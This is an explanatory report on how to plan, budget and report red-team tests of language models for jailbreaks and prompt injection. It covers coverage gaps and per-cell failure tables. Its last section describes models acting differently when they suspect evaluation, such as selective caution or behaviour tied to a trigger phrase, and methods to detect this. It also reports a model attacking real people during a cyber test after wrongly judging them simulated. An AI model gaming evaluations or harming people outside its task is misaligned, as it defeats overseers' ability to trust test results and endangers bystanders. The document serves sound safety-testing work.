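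Existing tests miss even some pairs of attack properties. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes prompt injections by nine properties with two categories each, which allows 512 combinations. The less commonly tested category of each property can be paired with the others in 36 ways, and 15 of these pairs never appeared in any attack in the benchmarks studied. Each category appeared in at least one attack, so a list of the categories covered would not have revealed the gap.

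*AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated system for attacking AI agents, covered all nine of its risk categories and all twelve of its strategies within its first 500 successful attacks. Of the 108 combinations of category and strategy, it had by then covered more than 95 in one type of test and more than 65 in the other, which left up to two fifths uncovered in the second type. These counts include only successful attacks, so the agent may have resisted a missing combination, or the system may never have tried it. A good coverage report would distinguish these two cases.

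The number of prompts is a poor measure of coverage, because a thousand rewordings of one comic sketch still cover only one framing. *SoK* (2026) sorts prompt injections into six classes by how attackers construct them and suggests counting the classes tried instead of the prompts. It has not tested whether this approach finds more failures.

### How laboratories and governments divide their effort

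Red teams differ widely in how they divide the work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, and found that some instructions asked testers to find any harmful behaviour while others named a single area, such as medicine or cybersecurity. Testers with an open brief can pursue whatever looks promising, but afterwards nobody may know which areas they skipped. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, describes this as a trade-off between coverage and depth.

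Official testing mostly starts from harm domains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems in domains that include cyber, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, is organised by both domain and setting. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the card as having separate parts on biological threats, cyber, harmlessness, agentic safety and alignment, with prompt injection and influence campaigns under agentic safety. The card also includes results from outside testers.

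Concentrating on the most dangerous domains makes sense but is expensive. Anthropic's biology tests included two research scenarios with sixteen participants each, which measured how much the model could help, not how easily it could be jailbroken. No developer could run exercises like that in fifty cells.

Organising tests by domain risks too little variety of framing within each domain. In the crossed studies, model rankings changed most when the framings had little in common, so a thorough biology test of direct questions is weak evidence of how models handle biology requests in code or through a tool. Covering biology and agents in separate chapters also doesn't test how agents handle biology requests.

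Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2 has stricter safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A failure rate measured on one therefore can't be used for the other in those two domains, although results elsewhere should be more similar.

### Spending a test budget in stages

Suppose a team can collect 10,000 responses from a new model, using the same ten domains and five framings. It could begin with a pilot of 2,000, with 40 different prompts in each cell and one response to each prompt. A cell with no failures in the pilot could still have a failure rate of up to 7 percent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent interval). With ten prompts used four times each, that limit could be as high as 26 percent, because each prompt might always work or never work.

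The team can then look for interactions between domain and framing. If the overall failure rate is 5 percent, the average for fraud is 6 and the average for fiction is 10, the model should fail on 11 percent of fraud requests presented as fiction if there is no interaction. An observed rate of 35 percent would be 24 points higher than predicted, while chance typically produces a difference of about 5 points with 40 attempts. If nearly all the combinations are close to their predictions, the team can concentrate on the weakest domains and framings. If many are far off, each combination needs its own test, and the team should spend more of its budget on covering more of them.

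These interactions concern a single model. To decide whether results from an older model can guide tests of a new one, the team needs estimates of the interactions between models and situations, which the generalizability coefficient takes into account. Those estimates require data on many models, so they are better made from shared datasets than from one red team's data.

When testers find a failure in one cell, they can check how far the weakness extends by testing the cells that share its domain or framing. If a spoiler model reveals football scores in Portuguese, they can ask about the other nine domains in Portuguese and about football scores under the other four framings, which adds 13 cells. Failures across the other domains would indicate a weakness in Portuguese, and failures across the other framings would indicate a weakness about football. No further failures would indicate that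 the weakness is confined to the original cell. Testers can't distinguish these cases with the balanced plan of ten cells, because it tests each domain under only one framing.

After that, the team can search adaptively, using each result to choose what to try next. The search should favour cells where failures seem likely or would be especially harmful, along with some that nobody has explored. An adaptive ranking test instead favours prompts with about an even chance of a safe response.

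Automated searches tend to repeat whatever has worked. In prompt injection tests described in *AutoPI* (2026), one system drew about 80 percent of its examples from two of its seven strategies, and OpenAI's automated red teamer, GPT-Red, settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against a single defender. Google DeepMind now rewards its red teamer for fundamentally different techniques, not new wordings. *AutoPI* recommends reporting coverage beside the attack success rate. A simpler safeguard is to reserve part of the search budget, perhaps half, for cells with no known failures.

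The team should keep search results separate from the pilot's failure rates, since searches are designed to find failures. It should also retest the worst cells with fresh prompts. If a model's true failure rate is 2 percent everywhere, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one of the fifty pilot cells will show 7.5 percent or more by luck. Reporting the highest observed rate without retesting would usually make this model look much more uneven than it is.

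Retraining can change which attacks work best, so it calls for another full round of tests. Short tests are useful between full rounds. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest running them throughout development to catch changes caused by fine-tuning, a new system prompt or a minor update. A 25-prompt test can detect a general loss of caution, but it will probably miss a new weakness in one cell.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers should have the access of employees, partly because a model may cause harm inside a company long before its release. Apollo is working to become such a tester, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Another reason to test earlier versions for jailbreaks is that comparing them can show which stage of training created a weakness.

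Models behind online services can also change without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one service's scored results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6 percent of TruthfulQA prompts, and concluded that its behaviour had changed. But the median difference between repeated runs on that benchmark was 25 percent, so a buyer who sees a similar difference should repeat the test before concluding that the developer changed the model.

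### Reporting results by cell

A useful report gives the number of failures and attempts in each cell and names the cells that nobody tested. Here are invented results for a spoiler model:

| | Direct | Comic sketch | Portuguese | Past tense | Through a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novels | 0 of 150 | 9 of 150 | 2 of 150 | 3 of 150 | Not tested |
| Football scores | 0 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 48 of 150 | 2 of 150 | 0 of 20 |
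| Birthday presents | 0 of 150 | 3 of 150 | 1 of 150 | Not tested | Not tested |

The overall failure rate of 4.1 percent (69 out of 1,670) doesn't show that the rate is 32 percent for football scores in Portuguese, or that the model has hardly been tested with tools. A zero in the table is also weaker evidence when there were fewer attempts. No failures in 150 attempts suggests a rate below about 2 percent, but no failures in 20 attempts is compatible with a rate of up to 14 percent.

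The report should also state how many different prompts were tested in each cell, which judge labelled the responses, whether filters were on and how many tries counted as one attempt. It should list any domains and framings that the team left out of the table, such as spoken requests. Publishing all this would also help attackers, because the table would show them where the model is weak. A developer could give the full table to regulators and outside testers, and publish the list of untested cells and the worst confirmed rate once it has fixed the known failures.

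### The test as a situation

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it becomes more cautious, every cell in the table will understate how susceptible the model is in ordinary use.

Person-fit statistics can reveal some behaviour of this kind. They measure how improbable a model's pattern of responses is, given its estimated ability. Suppose a spoiler model is expected to refuse a blunt request 90 percent of the time and a clever one 20 percent of the time. The chance that it refuses the blunt request but not the clever one is .9 × .8 = .72, while the chance of the reverse is .1 × .2 = .02. Both patterns score one out of two, but the second is 36 times less likely and is worth investigating.

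Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench prompts. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible on every prompt, only in the model's weakest harm category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10 percent of ordinary models, person-fit flagged 90 percent of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97 percent of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35 percent of the runs with extra caution on every prompt. A uniformly cautious model gives the same pattern of responses as an ordinary model with a higher safety ability.

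A second check compares a model's ability on a 40-prompt test with an earlier estimate. It flagged 84 percent of the uniformly cautious runs, and the two checks together flagged 94 to 97 percent of every type of run. But the earlier estimate must have been made while the model was behaving normally. If the model also recognised the earlier test, the two estimates will agree and both will be wrong.

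These rates come from about 30 runs of each type, with models following an instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to behave selectively might be harder to catch. If five models in a hundred behave selectively, person-fit will flag nearly all of them but also nine or ten honest models, so only about a third of the flags will be right. An honest model with uneven safety training may also produce an improbable pattern. A flag is therefore a reason to retest the surprising cells, and both selective behavior and uneven training would be worth finding.

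Testers can also vary whether the framing suggests to the model that it is being tested. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes giving a model the same questions about hazardous knowledge twice, once with a prompt indicating a monitored evaluation and once with a prompt indicating unmonitored deployment. A red team could do the same with jailbreaks and compare the failure rates cell by cell. Matching rates would be only modest reassurance, because a model may not believe a prompt that says it is unmonitored.

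Frontier models now very often consider whether they are being tested. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already listed among its limitations that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

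A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a measure that comes closer to capturing action. In 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic's system card for giving little information on the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

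A model that suspects it is being tested might refuse more because it expects someone to grade its answers, or refuse less because it believes that nothing in a test has real consequences. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think the setting is artificial.

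An unsafe answer is a failure whether or not the model recognized the prompt as a possible test, but a refusal is weaker evidence of safety if it did. Red teams could report failure rates separately for responses with and without signs of this recognition. Obviously harmful prompts are more likely both to look like tests and to be refused, which could distort the comparison. Comparing responses to the same prompt would remove most of that problem.
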